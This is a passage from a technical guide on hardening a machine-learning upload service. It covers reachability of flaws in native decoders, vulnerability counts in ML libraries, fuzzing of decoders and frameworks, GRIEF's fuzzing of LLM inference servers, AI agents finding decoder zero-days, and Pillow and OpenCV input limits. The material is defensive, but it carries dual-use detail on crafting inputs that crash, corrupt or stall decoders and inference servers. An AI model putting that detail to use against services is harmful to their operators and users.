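Many of the worst flaws are in C and C++ code, which a Python analyser can't trace. When Python calls a function in a compiled module, the analyser finds the function's name but no Python source code. The module links that name to a C function through a table that Python reads when it loads the module. The C function may then call a separately compiled library bundled with the package. A chain of calls from an upload to the TIFF decoder passes through Python code, the image package's compiled module and the TIFF library, but many tools stop where the Python code ends.

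Alexopoulos and colleagues combined PyCG, which they used for the Python code, with Ghidra, a US National Security Agency program for analysing compiled software, which they used for the rest. They found that 312 of the 3,831 packages they examined could reach a flaw, but the share differs greatly between libraries. Of 3,424 packages that required a version of Pillow with a flaw in FreeType, its font library, 104 (3%) could reach the flawed function. Of 107 that required a version of PyAV with the FFmpeg flaw CVE-2025-9951, 57 (53%) could reach it. Few programs use Pillow to draw text, but decoding media is the whole purpose of PyAV. Reachability analysis will therefore remove fewer findings for the decoders that a media service relies on.

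The total of 312 may be too low because PyCG misses calls, although many of these are on Python's built-in types and matter less here. The total may also include call chains that can never happen.

Running the service gives firmer evidence. Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote small Python programs that made a debugger stop at the flawed function. The bird team can do something similar on a test copy of its service:

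```
gdb -p 1234 -ex "break TIFFReadEncodedStrip" -ex "continue"
```

This command attaches the debugger GDB to process 1234 and pauses the process when it calls that function in the TIFF library. The team then uploads a TIFF, which doesn't need to be malformed. If the process pauses, uploads can reach the function. If it doesn't pause, a different TIFF might still reach the function. For example, Pillow reads uncompressed TIFFs with its own code, so testing with one would not show that a compressed TIFF reaches the library.

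A service can also call a flawed function without exposing it to attack. The FreeType flaw, for example, is in code that processes fonts. If the bird service prints captions in a font that the team installed, it may call the flawed function often, but no user can choose the font. Unlike a call graph, the map of inputs shows who controls the data at each step.

### Counting flaws in machine learning libraries

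Findings could be ranked by each library's record of past flaws. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues) and *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) both counted such flaws in machine learning libraries.

| Library | Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, to September 2021 | Lai and colleagues, to January 2023 |
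|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 250 | 2,154 |
| OpenCV | not studied | 563 |
| PyTorch | 75 | 217 |
| NumPy | 149 | not studied |
| pandas | 84 | not studied |
| Caffe | not studied | 70 |
| mlpack | 46 | not studied |
| Keras | not studied | 45 |
| SciPy | 42 | not studied |
| scikit-learn | 37 | not studied |
| **Total** | **683** | **3,049** |

Most of these flaws have no CVE. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues searched the projects' records of code changes for security-related words, then read the 5,609 candidates to pick out the 683. They counted CVEs only for TensorFlow, which had 36. Lai and colleagues combined 443 CVEs with a search of more than 10,000 changes. Their search terms included "crash", "abort" and "validation", so they also found many fixes that the developers may never have considered security-related.

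The tenfold gap between TensorFlow and PyTorch in the table probably reflects, in part, how flaws were reported and found, so it doesn't show that TensorFlow is ten times as dangerous. Of the five projects that Lai and colleagues studied, only TensorFlow published its own security advisories. The researchers also used those advisories to tune their search terms, so the search probably works best on how TensorFlow describes flaws. Code size explains little of the difference, since TensorFlow had about 3 million lines of C, C++ and Python code and PyTorch about 2 million. The number of TensorFlow vulnerabilities in NVD rose from 34 in 2020 to 243 in 2021, more likely because people looked harder than because the code became seven times worse in a year.

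The types of flaw are more informative. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues classified 33% of the flaws as memory management and 28.9% as numerical errors. But 133 of the 226 memory management flaws were leaks, in which a program doesn't release memory it has finished with. NumPy had 64 of these leaks. A leak can eventually stop a service, but it doesn't let an attacker overwrite data. Buffer errors, which include out-of-bounds writes, made up 14% of the flaws. The numerical errors included 145 integer overflows, but also 30 cases of insufficient precision, which many security teams wouldn't count as vulnerabilities.

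### When a crash counts as a security flaw

Suppose a framework function expects a positive length and crashes the process when given −1. Some maintainers treat this as an ordinary bug, because the caller passed an invalid argument and a researcher who does this on their own computer harms nobody else. Automated testing can find hundreds of such crashes. If the maintainers handled each one as a vulnerability, with a private report, a CVE and an urgent release, they would have less time for flaws that let an attacker take control.

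TensorFlow's security policy treats access to memory that the program doesn't own as a vulnerability. It used to cover assertion failures too, in which the program detects an impossible value and stops itself, but the maintainers later excluded those that only end the process. Such a change can lower a project's CVE count without any improvement in the code. PyTorch's policy puts more responsibility on users. It compares models to programs and advises people to run untrusted models in isolation. NVD's record for CVE-2025-2953, a crash in one of PyTorch's pooling functions, cites that policy and notes doubts about whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

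Operators of public services see the same crash differently because they don't control who sends requests. If a stranger can send the −1, that person can stop the service for everyone, as often as they like. vLLM is server software, and its developers published CVEs for crashes caused by an embedding of the wrong size and by a one-pixel image.

Both views are reasonable for the software that each group has in mind, but when maintainers fix a crash as an ordinary bug, no CVE appears and operators' scanners don't flag the flaw. The bird team should therefore check the release notes of the libraries that parse its users' files for crash fixes, whatever the project calls them. It should judge each crash by who can trigger it and how many users would lose the service.

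### How fast attackers move

Two public sources help show whether attackers are using a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. A reachable flaw that appears in the catalogue needs action first. Absence from the catalogue is weaker evidence, because somebody has to notice an attack and report it before the flaw is listed. The second source, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days.

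Attacks are also getting faster. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were using AI agents built on software originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences. Johnson also describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, in which an agent with very basic instructions found and exploited an SQL injection flaw within 90 minutes. Such a flaw lets a user's text act as a command to a database. Exploiting memory corruption in a decoder is usually harder, so the 90-minute figure can't be assumed to apply to the flaws in this section.

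The weaknesses these attacks exploited weren't new, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agents search exhaustively, cost little to run and can find an unprotected API in minutes. For now, they are also noisy enough for defenders to detect easily.

The number of vulnerabilities being found is also growing. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in October, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

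All this weakens the case for postponing the fix for a reachable flaw just because nobody has reported an attack. It also means an old endpoint isn't safe just because people have forgotten about it. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A small team can't patch hundreds of findings that quickly, but it may manage the two or three that strangers can reach.

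### Ranking four findings

Suppose the scanner's report for the bird service includes these four invented findings:

| Finding | CVSS 3.1 | Lacks the fix? | Does outside input reach it? | Worst result | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message reader in a distributed-training package | 9.8 | Yes | No, the service never loads it | Takeover | Yes |
| Encryption library from Debian | 9.1 | No, Debian backported it | Yes | Stolen or altered data | No |
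| TIFF decoder bundled with the image package | 7.8 | Yes | Yes, through photo uploads | Takeover | No |
| Sound decoder | 7.5 | Yes | Yes, through recordings | Endless loop | Yes |

The team should start with the TIFF decoder, even though two other findings have higher CVSS scores, because those two can't currently harm the service. The TIFF flaw is scored 7.8 on the assumption, common for image software, that an attacker has to persuade someone to open a file on their own computer. But the bird service opens every upload automatically. Rescored as a network attack that needs no help from a user, the flaw gets 9.8. The service isn't meant to accept TIFFs, so the team can block them while it prepares the update.

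The sound decoder comes next, because a hang ends when the team restarts the process, while a takeover could expose every user's uploads. Attackers are already using the sound decoder's flaw, though, so it may well cause trouble sooner. A team whose service must never stop, such as one that monitors hospital patients, could reasonably fix the sound decoder first. The bird team can turn off recordings for a day and fix both.

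The training package has the highest score, and there are known attacks on it, but the running process doesn't load it and it can't be reached through any open port. The team should confirm this from the list of loaded files and open ports, not just from a call graph. Since the service doesn't train models, the team can remove the package in the next ordinary release. If someone starts using it before then, it becomes the top priority.

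The encryption library needs no repair. The team records a VEX statement with the exact Debian package version and moves on.

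## Testing the stack with malformed input

A scanner finds only flaws that somebody has already disclosed. To find others before an attacker does, the bird team can fuzz its service by running the code that reads uploads on millions of generated files. The team should fuzz the decoders first, because strangers can reach them and most are native libraries.

### How a fuzzer works its way into a decoder

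Random bytes make poor test files. If a decoder expects a particular four-byte marker at the start, only one random file in 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) gets past the first check. A coverage-guided fuzzer avoids this by recording which parts of the program each file runs. Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*, describe the basic loop:

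1. Start with a collection of seed files, such as a few valid JPEGs.
2. Pick a file from the collection and change it at random, for example by flipping a bit or deleting a block.
3. Run the decoder on the changed file. Extra instructions, added by the compiler, record every branch the decoder takes.
4. If the file made the decoder take a new branch, add the file to the collection. Otherwise discard it.
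5. If the decoder crashed, hung or used too much memory, save the file as a failure.
6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the decoder compares the marker one byte at a time. A file with the right first byte gets one branch further than the others, so the fuzzer keeps it and then changes the second byte. Each byte takes about 256 tries on average, or 1,024 for all four, not counting tries that change some other part of the file. If the decoder compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct marker reaches no new branch, which is one reason to start from valid files.

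Small seed files work best because a random change is more likely to hit the tables and sizes that come before the picture data. In a JPEG these take up roughly 600 bytes, so a random one-byte change hits them once in 5,000 tries in a three-million-byte photograph, but more than half the time in a 1,000-byte picture.

A file that makes the decoder fail usually contains a lot of data unrelated to the failure. The fuzzer can shrink the file by repeatedly removing a piece, rerunning the decoder, and keeping the shorter version if it still fails. If every cut removed half the file, 15 cuts would reduce three million bytes to fewer than 100. A developer can compare a file that short with the format's specification by hand.

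### A harness for the bird service

A harness is a small program that passes each generated file to the code under test. The bird team should test its own preprocessing function, because that function decides which decoder runs and what happens to the result. With Atheris, Google's fuzzer for Python, the harness could look like this:

```python
import sys
import atheris
import numpy as np

with atheris.instrument_imports():
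    from birds.photos import prepare, BadUpload

def test_one(data):
    try:
        tensor = prepare(data)
    except BadUpload:
        return
    assert tensor.shape == (1, 3, 224, 224)
    assert np.isfinite(tensor).all()

atheris.Setup(sys.argv, test_one)
atheris.Fuzz()
```

The harness passes a test if `prepare` either rejects the file with the team's own `BadUpload` error or returns a tensor of the right shape with no infinite or undefined values. Any other outcome is a failure, including an unexpected Python exception. Catching every exception would hide errors like the one that let a one-pixel picture stop vLLM.

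Many out-of-bounds writes don't crash the program, so the team also needs a memory-error detector. AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature, puts forbidden zones around each block of memory and checks every read and write. When a decoder writes 120 pixels into a buffer that holds 100, AddressSanitizer stops the program at the 101st and prints the line of code responsible. It can miss a write that jumps over the forbidden zone into another block.

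Pip normally installs packages built without AddressSanitizer's checks or the instructions that record branches, so the team has to compile Pillow and its native libraries itself, using the versions in its SBOM. Otherwise the fuzzer can track only the branches in the Python code and has no branch data to guide it inside the decoder, where the worst flaws are.

This command adds the limits:

```
python fuzz_photos.py seeds/ -timeout=10 -rss_limit_mb=2048 -max_total_time=86400
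```

The fuzzer reports any file that takes longer than 10 seconds to process or pushes memory use above two gigabytes, and it stops after 24 hours. The time and memory limits should be well above what a large, valid photograph needs on the test machine, where AddressSanitizer slows everything down.

### When to stop, and what to do with the failures

Fuzzing can't show that a decoder has no flaws, so the team needs to decide in advance when to stop. One workable rule is to fuzz each format for 24 hours, then stop if the last six hours of fuzzing reached no new code branches and every failure has an explanation. If fuzzing is still reaching new branches, the team continues for up to three days. The team records the hours, the number of files and the library versions, and runs the harness again whenever a decoder changes, starting from the test files it has already collected.

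The numbers in that rule are a judgement. Researchers choose theirs mainly to fit the machines they have. Qin and colleagues gave each framework function 10 minutes when comparing tools and eight hours when looking for new bugs. Running all 1,813 testable functions one after another for eight hours each would take about 20 months. A service with three or four upload paths can test each one for much longer.

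People's time is often scarcer than computing time. Qin and colleagues spent 10 to 30 minutes on each suspected bug, checking whether it was a duplicate and whether it also occurred through the framework's Python interface. Many files are likely to trigger the same flaw, so the team should group them by the line where the program failed before reading any closely.

### Turning a wrong answer into a crash

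A standard fuzzer detects crashes and hangs but not wrong labels. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) addressed this with a simple method they called steered fuzzing. They ran the fuzzer AFL on OpenCV's face detector, starting with a photograph of a person.

They made two changes to the program. First, they caught memory faults in the code that reads the image and made the program exit normally, so AFL didn't report them as crashes. Then they added a few lines after the face detector to crash the program if the detector found no face. AFL needed no changes, and every crash it reported now came from a picture in which OpenCV had missed the face.

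After trying 10.1 million altered pictures, the fuzzer AFL produced a JPEG that OpenCV decoded incorrectly but Google Photos displayed with the face clearly visible. The method worked in all five trials. The fault was in how OpenCV read the file, so unlike an adversarial example, the picture didn't depend on anything the detector had learned.

The researchers found seven bugs in total:

| Software | Bugs | Worst result |
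|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Two memory corruption flaws and one drawing error | Takeover, or a missed face |
| Malheur, which groups malware samples by behaviour | One memory corruption flaw and one loss of precision | Samples in the wrong groups |
| libarchive, which opens compressed archives for Malheur | One memory corruption flaw | Takeover |
| scikit-learn | One loss of precision | Wrong predictions |

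The researchers found the scikit-learn bug by reading the code rather than by fuzzing, because AFL didn't work with Python. They never found an input that made Malheur's loss of precision change a group.

Malheur's memory corruption flaw let one bad archive overwrite the numbers that described other people's samples, the kind of damage Xiao and colleagues said was possible in OpenCV. Stevens and colleagues demonstrated the Malheur attack only with the operating system's random placement of memory turned off, so a real attacker would also have needed a leaked address.

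The researchers tried opening each image with Python's imaging library before passing it to OpenCV. Of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, only 7 passed this check, which is 0.22% (the paper misprints it as 0.0022%). But the check runs a second decoder on the same untrusted file, and it doesn't stop valid JPEGs that OpenCV renders incorrectly.

The three flaws that allowed takeover or denial of service got CVE numbers, but those that only caused wrong results did not, and maintainers marked many of them "WONTFIX". An operator who relies on CVEs will therefore hear little about flaws that change a model's answers.

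The bird team could use the same method by adding a line to its harness that fails when a photograph of a kingfisher gets another label. Many of these failures would be useless, because a fuzzer can damage a picture so much that it no longer shows a kingfisher. Comparing the pixels from two decoders avoids that problem, since they should roughly agree even on a damaged picture.

### Why coverage says little about a neural network

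Adding the model to the harness creates a second difficulty. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that a neural network is mostly a series of matrix multiplications, and many of the branches in its code depend on the size of the matrices rather than the numbers in them. After preprocessing, every photograph is a 1 × 3 × 224 × 224 tensor, so images of a kingfisher, a heron and a grey square all take nearly the same path. The first image covers almost all the branches that any image will, so coverage gives the fuzzer no basis for keeping one file over another.

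TensorFuzz, a tool for testing neural networks, records the outputs of one or more layers for each input and keeps a new input only if those outputs are far enough from all earlier ones. One test used a classifier of handwritten digits trained with a deliberately careless formula for its error. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no picture in its dataset caused a numerical error, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that produced NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined result such as 0 ÷ 0.

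Running the model is also slow. If it takes 50 milliseconds per picture, the 10.1 million pictures in the face experiment would take almost six days. A decoder that handles 1,000 small files a second would process them in under three hours. For most teams, it makes sense to fuzz the code up to the finished tensor and test the model separately.

### Valid but extreme arguments

The framework's own functions take tensors rather than files, so they need different tests. A function that multiplies two matrices rejects nearly every random pair because their shapes don't match, and the fuzzer ends up testing the same rejection millions of times.

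Qin and colleagues' harness builds a valid tensor from whatever bytes the fuzzer supplies. For PyTorch, it supports 12 number types and chooses one by dividing the first byte by 12 and taking the remainder. If the first byte is 19, the remainder is 7, which stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers. The second byte is divided by 4 to set the number of dimensions, so a value of 10 leaves a remainder of 2 and the tensor has two dimensions. The next bytes give their lengths, say 3 and 4, and the rest fill in the 12 values. If the fuzzer changes the second byte to 11, the remainder is 3 and the tensor gets a third dimension. Every change produces a usable tensor, so the ordinary fuzzing loop works.

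Writing such a harness by hand for more than a thousand functions would take too long, so the researchers had a language model write them from the documentation. If a harness doesn't compile or call the right function, the model tries again, up to a set number of times. Once a harness works, the tests run without the model, at full speed. In the same time, their tool produced 1,182 times as many PyTorch inputs as TitanFuzz, which uses a language model to generate the tests themselves. It found 42 new bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, 14 of which were cases where the CPU and GPU gave different results.

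One bug was in a PyTorch function that lists combinations. Choosing 10 items from 11, with repeats allowed, gives 184,756 combinations. PyTorch first built all 11¹⁰ (about 26 billion) ordered selections, then removed the duplicates. The call was valid and the input tiny, but the process ran out of memory or hung.

Duan, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries*, tested 7,718 functions in twelve libraries for 60 seconds each. Their tool, VistaFuzz, extracts each argument's permitted range from the documentation and tries values at the limits of that range, and also infinity and NaN where the documentation allows them. They reported 74 issues, of which developers have confirmed 47 and fixed 38.

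Passing 713 to the function `i0` exposed one of these bugs in seven libraries, including SciPy, NumPy and PyTorch. For large x, `i0(x)` is close to eˣ ÷ √(2πx). At 713 the answer is about 6.7 × 10³⁰⁷, just below the largest 64-bit floating-point number, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. But e⁷¹³ alone is about 4.5 × 10³⁰⁹, so a program that calculates it before dividing gets infinity. The program doesn't crash, and the infinity passes into the next calculation.

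Of the 74 issues, 63 were wrong infinities or NaNs of this kind. OpenCV was the exception, with eight crashes among its nine issues. In one, a point near the edge of a 500 by 500 picture caused OpenCV to try to access a location outside the picture, and an internal check failed. The researchers count unexpected Python exceptions as crashes, so some of these crashes would cause only one request to a service to fail.

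Other wrong results look like ordinary numbers. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read an old bug report, find a similar function and write a test that includes the expected answer. This method found 79 new bugs, 12 of which have CVEs. In PyTorch, 31 of the bugs were silent. Almost three quarters of those had existed for more than three years, and comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 96% of them.

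These tools still miss many bugs. Duan and colleagues ran six methods on 27 known bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, and the two best found 12 each. VistaFuzz can't find flaws that need input outside the documented limits. Its researchers give the example of a crash on a tensor with zero elements, which an earlier tool had found. NumPy's `pad` and llama.cpp's RPC server had the same kind of flaw.

The bird team has little reason to fuzz all of PyTorch, since uploads reach the model only as tensors of one shape. It should instead test extreme and invalid values wherever users can choose a tensor's shape or contents, as with the assistant's embeddings. Ordinary tests for an empty tensor, a tensor with one wrong dimension and a tensor containing NaN take minutes to write.

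### GRIEF and requests that are all valid

The tests described so far send one input at a time. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that take several inputs to trigger. An inference server processes many requests together and saves intermediate results in a KV cache, which it reuses when two requests begin with the same text. A mistake in this sharing can let one user's request affect another's.

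The fuzzer GRIEF generates timed traces, which are lists of events such as "send request A at 0 milliseconds, send B at 5, cancel A at 12". It changes the times, adds or removes events, and joins parts of different traces. It keeps traces that cause unusual delays or put heavy pressure on the cache, much as an ordinary fuzzer keeps files that reach new branches of the code.

Confirming a failure is harder than with a decoder, because a language model can give two slightly different answers without any bug. GRIEF reruns a suspicious trace under controlled conditions, with random sampling turned off, and finds the first token that differs. If the original token has a probability of 40% in the second run and the new one 41%, a tiny rounding difference could explain the change, so GRIEF dismisses the case. If the original token has a probability of 0.01% and the new one 98%, rounding can't explain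 it, and GRIEF reports a failure. For some failures, GRIEF also checks the server's record of cache use, and these failures must recur in at least two thirds of the repeated runs.

The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each. The abstract reports 15 vulnerabilities, but the table of findings adds up to 13: seven cases in which requests corrupted shared data, four severe slowdowns, and two crashes or hangs. Developers have confirmed ten, and two have CVEs.

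In the corruption cases, the server stayed up and returned fluent but wrong answers. In one test question, the model had to add 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. It answered 87 when it processed the question alone, but 63 in all ten trials alongside the attacker's request, because it left out the 24. The attacker couldn't control what the wrong answer was. Replacing the text of the attacking request with either of two unrelated texts left the corrupted answers unchanged.

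In the slowdown test, eight clients sent ordinary requests to vLLM while one attacker repeated a single valid request, never more than one at a time. Zhao and colleagues report that other users waited 1,361 times as long for their first token, but in their detailed figures the median wait rose from 12.1 milliseconds to 18.8 seconds, a ratio of about 1,550. Both ratios understate the harm because they include only requests that got an answer, and only 16 did in 47 minutes. Service returned to normal when the attacker stopped.

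The cause was extra work for the main processor. The attacker's request made the operating system repeatedly pause the one loop that drives every request, while the GPU was partly idle. A limit on simultaneous requests per user wouldn't have helped, because the attacker had only one open.

GRIEF found the crash in about two minutes, on an SGLang server that offered several adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task). The trace that triggered it had 53 events, each harmless by itself. The server kept answering normally for a while before it failed, so a developer who looked only at the last request in the log would have blamed the wrong one.

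These requests were valid, so no parser could have rejected them. A team that fuzzes every decoder can still have a server that one customer can stall. The researchers produced both the slowdown and the crash with a very small model on a fast GPU, so an overloaded machine doesn't explain either, but they tested only two servers in a few configurations.

The bird team can run a simpler version of the test. It asks the assistant 50 questions one at a time, with random sampling turned off, and saves the answers. It then asks the same questions again while other clients send long requests, short requests and cancellations, and compares the answers and waiting times. Some answers will differ because of rounding, so the team should look at the token probabilities before it reports a bug.

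### AI finds flaws in decoders that people had already fuzzed

Google has fuzzed FFmpeg on a large scale for more than a decade, and *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes* (Jurczyk and Coldwind, 2014) describes the early work. AI systems that read code and then test for the flaws they suspect are still finding more. *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, from the security company depthfirst, reports that the company's AI agent found 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities after Google and Anthropic had both examined the code intensively. depthfirst sells that agent, but FFmpeg's developers can easily check a list of specific flaws.

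The extra reports were already slowing FFmpeg's development in 2025. In *fuzzer and security issues*, posted that August, the developer Niedermayer (2025) counted 17 open vulnerabilities and 57 open issues of all kinds listed for FFmpeg in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. New reports seemed to be arriving faster, some written entirely by Google's AI system Big Sleep, and they were one reason version 8.0 was late.

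An argument followed that autumn over a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for a 1995 computer game's video format. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the maintainers objected to a very rich company using AI to find bugs in volunteers' code without supplying fixes. TechSpot notes that they still fixed the bug quickly.

The maintainers had a point about priorities, since hardly anyone needs to play that game's videos. But a stranger can still make the game's decoder run on any server whose copy of FFmpeg includes it. Operators can prevent this by using a build without the decoder.

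By late 2026 the main problem was the number of valid reports. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, had fuzzed it for years and had already fixed everything an OpenAI system found. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes how he then signed up for a free scanner from Anthropic and received 372 reports in one email, each with a way to reproduce the flaw. He found no false alarms. He maintains the project alone as a hobby, and its policy of fixing known vulnerabilities within 24 hours would leave him less than four minutes for each report.

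*90 Days Later* (Typanski, 2026) reports that Zeek, a network monitor with a larger team, published 74 security advisories within a few months. Zeek had also undergone years of fuzzing and memory-error detection. Neither program is a media decoder, but both parse untrusted data in many formats, as do libraries such as libtiff, which have far fewer people checking their code.

A long history of fuzzing is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was two years ago. Operators should also expect fixes to arrive in large batches, and some known flaws to remain unfixed because nobody has had time to repair them. When the bird team's own harness finds a flaw in a decoder, the team should report it privately, with the reduced file, the exact version and the output from AddressSanitizer. A tested fix would also save the maintainers work.

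## Rejecting bad input and isolating the code that parses it

Fuzzing misses some flaws no matter how long it runs, and others go months before anyone writes a fix. The bird team can still limit the harm by rejecting most bad uploads before a decoder runs, and by isolating the decoder so that a crash or takeover affects one upload instead of the whole service.

### Six checks, cheapest first

The cheapest checks should run first, because an attacker can send bad files as fast as the service can reject them.

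| Check | What it stops | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the request | Uploads too big to store | Small files that expand enormously |
| Permitted formats | Files for decoders the service doesn't need | Malformed files in a permitted format |
| Declared dimensions | Pictures too large to decode, and empty ones | Files whose contents don't match their header |
| Decoding under limits | Endless loops and runaway memory use | Memory corruption and wrong pixels |
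| Shape and number type of the tensor | Input that the model's code never planned for | Bad values in a tensor of the right shape |
| Finite values | NaN and infinity | A wrong picture made of ordinary numbers |

The server has to enforce its size limit by counting the bytes of a request as they arrive, because a request can leave out its length. It needs the same limit for files it downloads from links, and a limit on the number of files per request.

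### Permitted formats

Most formats announce themselves in their first few bytes. Every PNG, for example, starts with the same eight. The service can compare those bytes with a short list without parsing anything. The type stated in the request is no more reliable than the file name, since the sender writes both. As Pillow's *Security* explains, the library has more than 40 parsers, and a program can name the ones it wants:

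```python
picture = Image.open(upload, formats=["JPEG", "PNG"])
```

A flaw that Pillow's maintainers fixed in October 2026 shows why a service should permit only the image formats it needs. A crafted file in the FlashPix format could run an attacker's command as soon as a program called `Image.open`, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026). The attack needed an optional package, olefile, but no action by a user. Hardly any service needs FlashPix images, and one that permitted only JPEG and PNG would not have run the FlashPix reader. The same release, version 13.0.0, fixed an overflow that a crafted JPEG could cause when a program made a thumbnail, and restricting formats would not have blocked that file on a service that accepts JPEG.

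A format list is also a quick emergency measure. In August 2026 the developers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, learned that a flaw in the library libheif let attackers run code through AVIF images. The new releases switched off AVIF processing until a repaired library was available (Story, Rahal and Silbermann, 2026, *August 2026 Security Release*).

The team's rules should cover EPS separately, because Pillow opens EPS pictures by starting another program, Ghostscript. Pillow's maintainers advise blocking the format before a file reaches Pillow. Until version 13.0.0, Pillow also passed the file's name to Ghostscript without checking it, and Ghostscript could interpret a malicious name as instructions, even if the picture itself was harmless. A service avoids problems of this kind if it stores each upload under a random name that it generates.

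### A small file that needs 10.8 gigabytes

Suppose a file's header declares a picture of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels, or 900 million in total. The memory it needs depends on how the program stores each pixel:

| Form | Bytes per pixel | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit colour | 3 | 2.7 GB |
| 8-bit colour as Pillow stores it | 4 | 3.6 GB |
| 32-bit floating-point numbers, three colours | 12 | 10.8 GB |

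A program that converts the 8-bit picture to floats usually holds both versions in memory for a moment, which takes at least 13.5 GB. Four such uploads at once would need at least 54 GB.

A 32 KiB PNG can decode to 1 GiB at four bytes per pixel, according to *Image.ConstructorOptions.maxPixels* in the manual for Bun, a JavaScript runtime. At that ratio, an image of 900 million pixels fits in about 110 kilobytes, far below any sensible limit on request size.

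The order of the steps also affects how much memory the service uses on legitimate uploads. The bird model takes only 150,528 numbers as input, or 0.6 MB as floats. Converting a 4,000 by 3,000 photograph to floats before shrinking it takes 144 MB for the floats alone, while shrinking the 8-bit picture first keeps memory use to at most a few times the original 36 MB.

Sound needs an equivalent calculation. An hour of stereo at 48,000 samples per second takes 48,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 4 bytes, or 1.4 GB, when decoded to floats, but the compressed file can be very small if the hour is silent. Animations and videos also need a limit on the number of frames, and vLLM had no such limit for its series of JPEG images.

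Input sizes need a minimum as well as a maximum. A recording with no samples made the sound classifier hang in NumPy's `pad`, and a one-pixel picture stopped vLLM. The bird team could require pictures to be at least 32 pixels on each side, since smaller ones don't show enough detail to identify a bird.

### The limits in Pillow and OpenCV

Pillow and OpenCV both compare an image's declared size with a limit, but their limits differ greatly. The manual for Pillow 12.2.0 gives `MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS` as 89,478,485, which is about a quarter of a gigabyte at three bytes per pixel. Pillow only warns when an image exceeds that number, and raises an error when it exceeds twice that number. OpenCV allows 2³⁰ pixels in total and 2²⁰ on each side. It also refuses AVIF and WebP files larger than 64 MB.

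| | Pillow 12.2.0 | OpenCV |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Above 89,478,485 pixels | None |
| Refusal | Above 178,956,970 pixels | Above 1,073,741,824 pixels |
| Largest accepted picture at three bytes per pixel | 0.54 GB | 3.2 GB |
| The 30,000 by 30,000 picture | Refused | Accepted |

So a service that reads the example file with OpenCV's defaults will try to decode it. NVIDIA's image decoding library, nvImageCodec, has no size limit unless the operator sets one, according to NVIDIA's *Environment variables*. It does limit progressive JPEGs, which store a picture as a series of passes over the whole image, to 256 passes. Without that limit, a small file with thousands of passes could keep the decoder busy for a long time.

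None of these defaults suits the bird service. Its team might accept up to 50 million pixels, enough for nearly all phone photographs, and reject the rest with a message that asks for a smaller picture. Some phones can take pictures of 200 million pixels, which Pillow refuses by default anyway. Pillow's maintainers also recommend treating the warning as an error:

```python
warnings.simplefilter("error", Image.DecompressionBombWarning)
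```

OpenCV reads its image size limits from environment variables such as `OPENCV_IO_MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS`. Setting them from inside a Python program doesn't work on every system, so they belong in the container's configuration.

Pillow's limit has a weakness of its own, because one setting covers every picture that the process opens. The manual for Hydrax, another Python package, carries a warning about this next to a function that changes the setting. In February 2026 a contributor to DeepForest, a package that finds trees in aerial photographs, ran into the limit with large images. The contributor, musaqlain (2026), proposed switching it off whenever a program imports DeepForest. That makes sense for a scientist with trusted aerial images. But a web service that imported such a package would lose the limit for its users' uploads too, without any change to its own code. The team can look for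 this in its installed packages:

```
grep -rn "MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS" /path/to/site-packages
```

A limit also helps only where the code applies it. Until April 2026, Pillow decompressed data in FITS files, an astronomy format, without any limit, according to Pillow's *12.2.0 (2026-04-01)* (2026). Pillow's *12.3.0* lists more checks that had been missing, for fonts, GD images and compressed data in PDFs, and a fix for excessive memory use in JPEG 2000 files that an earlier security fix had introduced. The number of pixels also doesn't fully determine how much memory an image needs. According to Bun's manual, a PNG with one very wide row can need 20 bytes per pixel during decoding. The team therefore needs the operating system to enforce a limit, because only the operating system can provide one that holds even if the library's arithmetic is wrong.

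### Checking a file already means parsing it

A program has to find a picture's dimensions before it can compare them with a limit. In a PNG, they are always at the same place near the start. In a JPEG, the program has to skip from block to block using each block's length, and a mistake there can cause the endless loop described in the first section. In a TIFF, the dimensions are in a table that may be anywhere in the file, and the header gives the table's position.

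Pillow's `verify` function checks a file for damage without decoding the pixels, but it still runs Pillow's code on an untrusted file. The FlashPix flaw took effect during `Image.open`, before the program could check the image's size.

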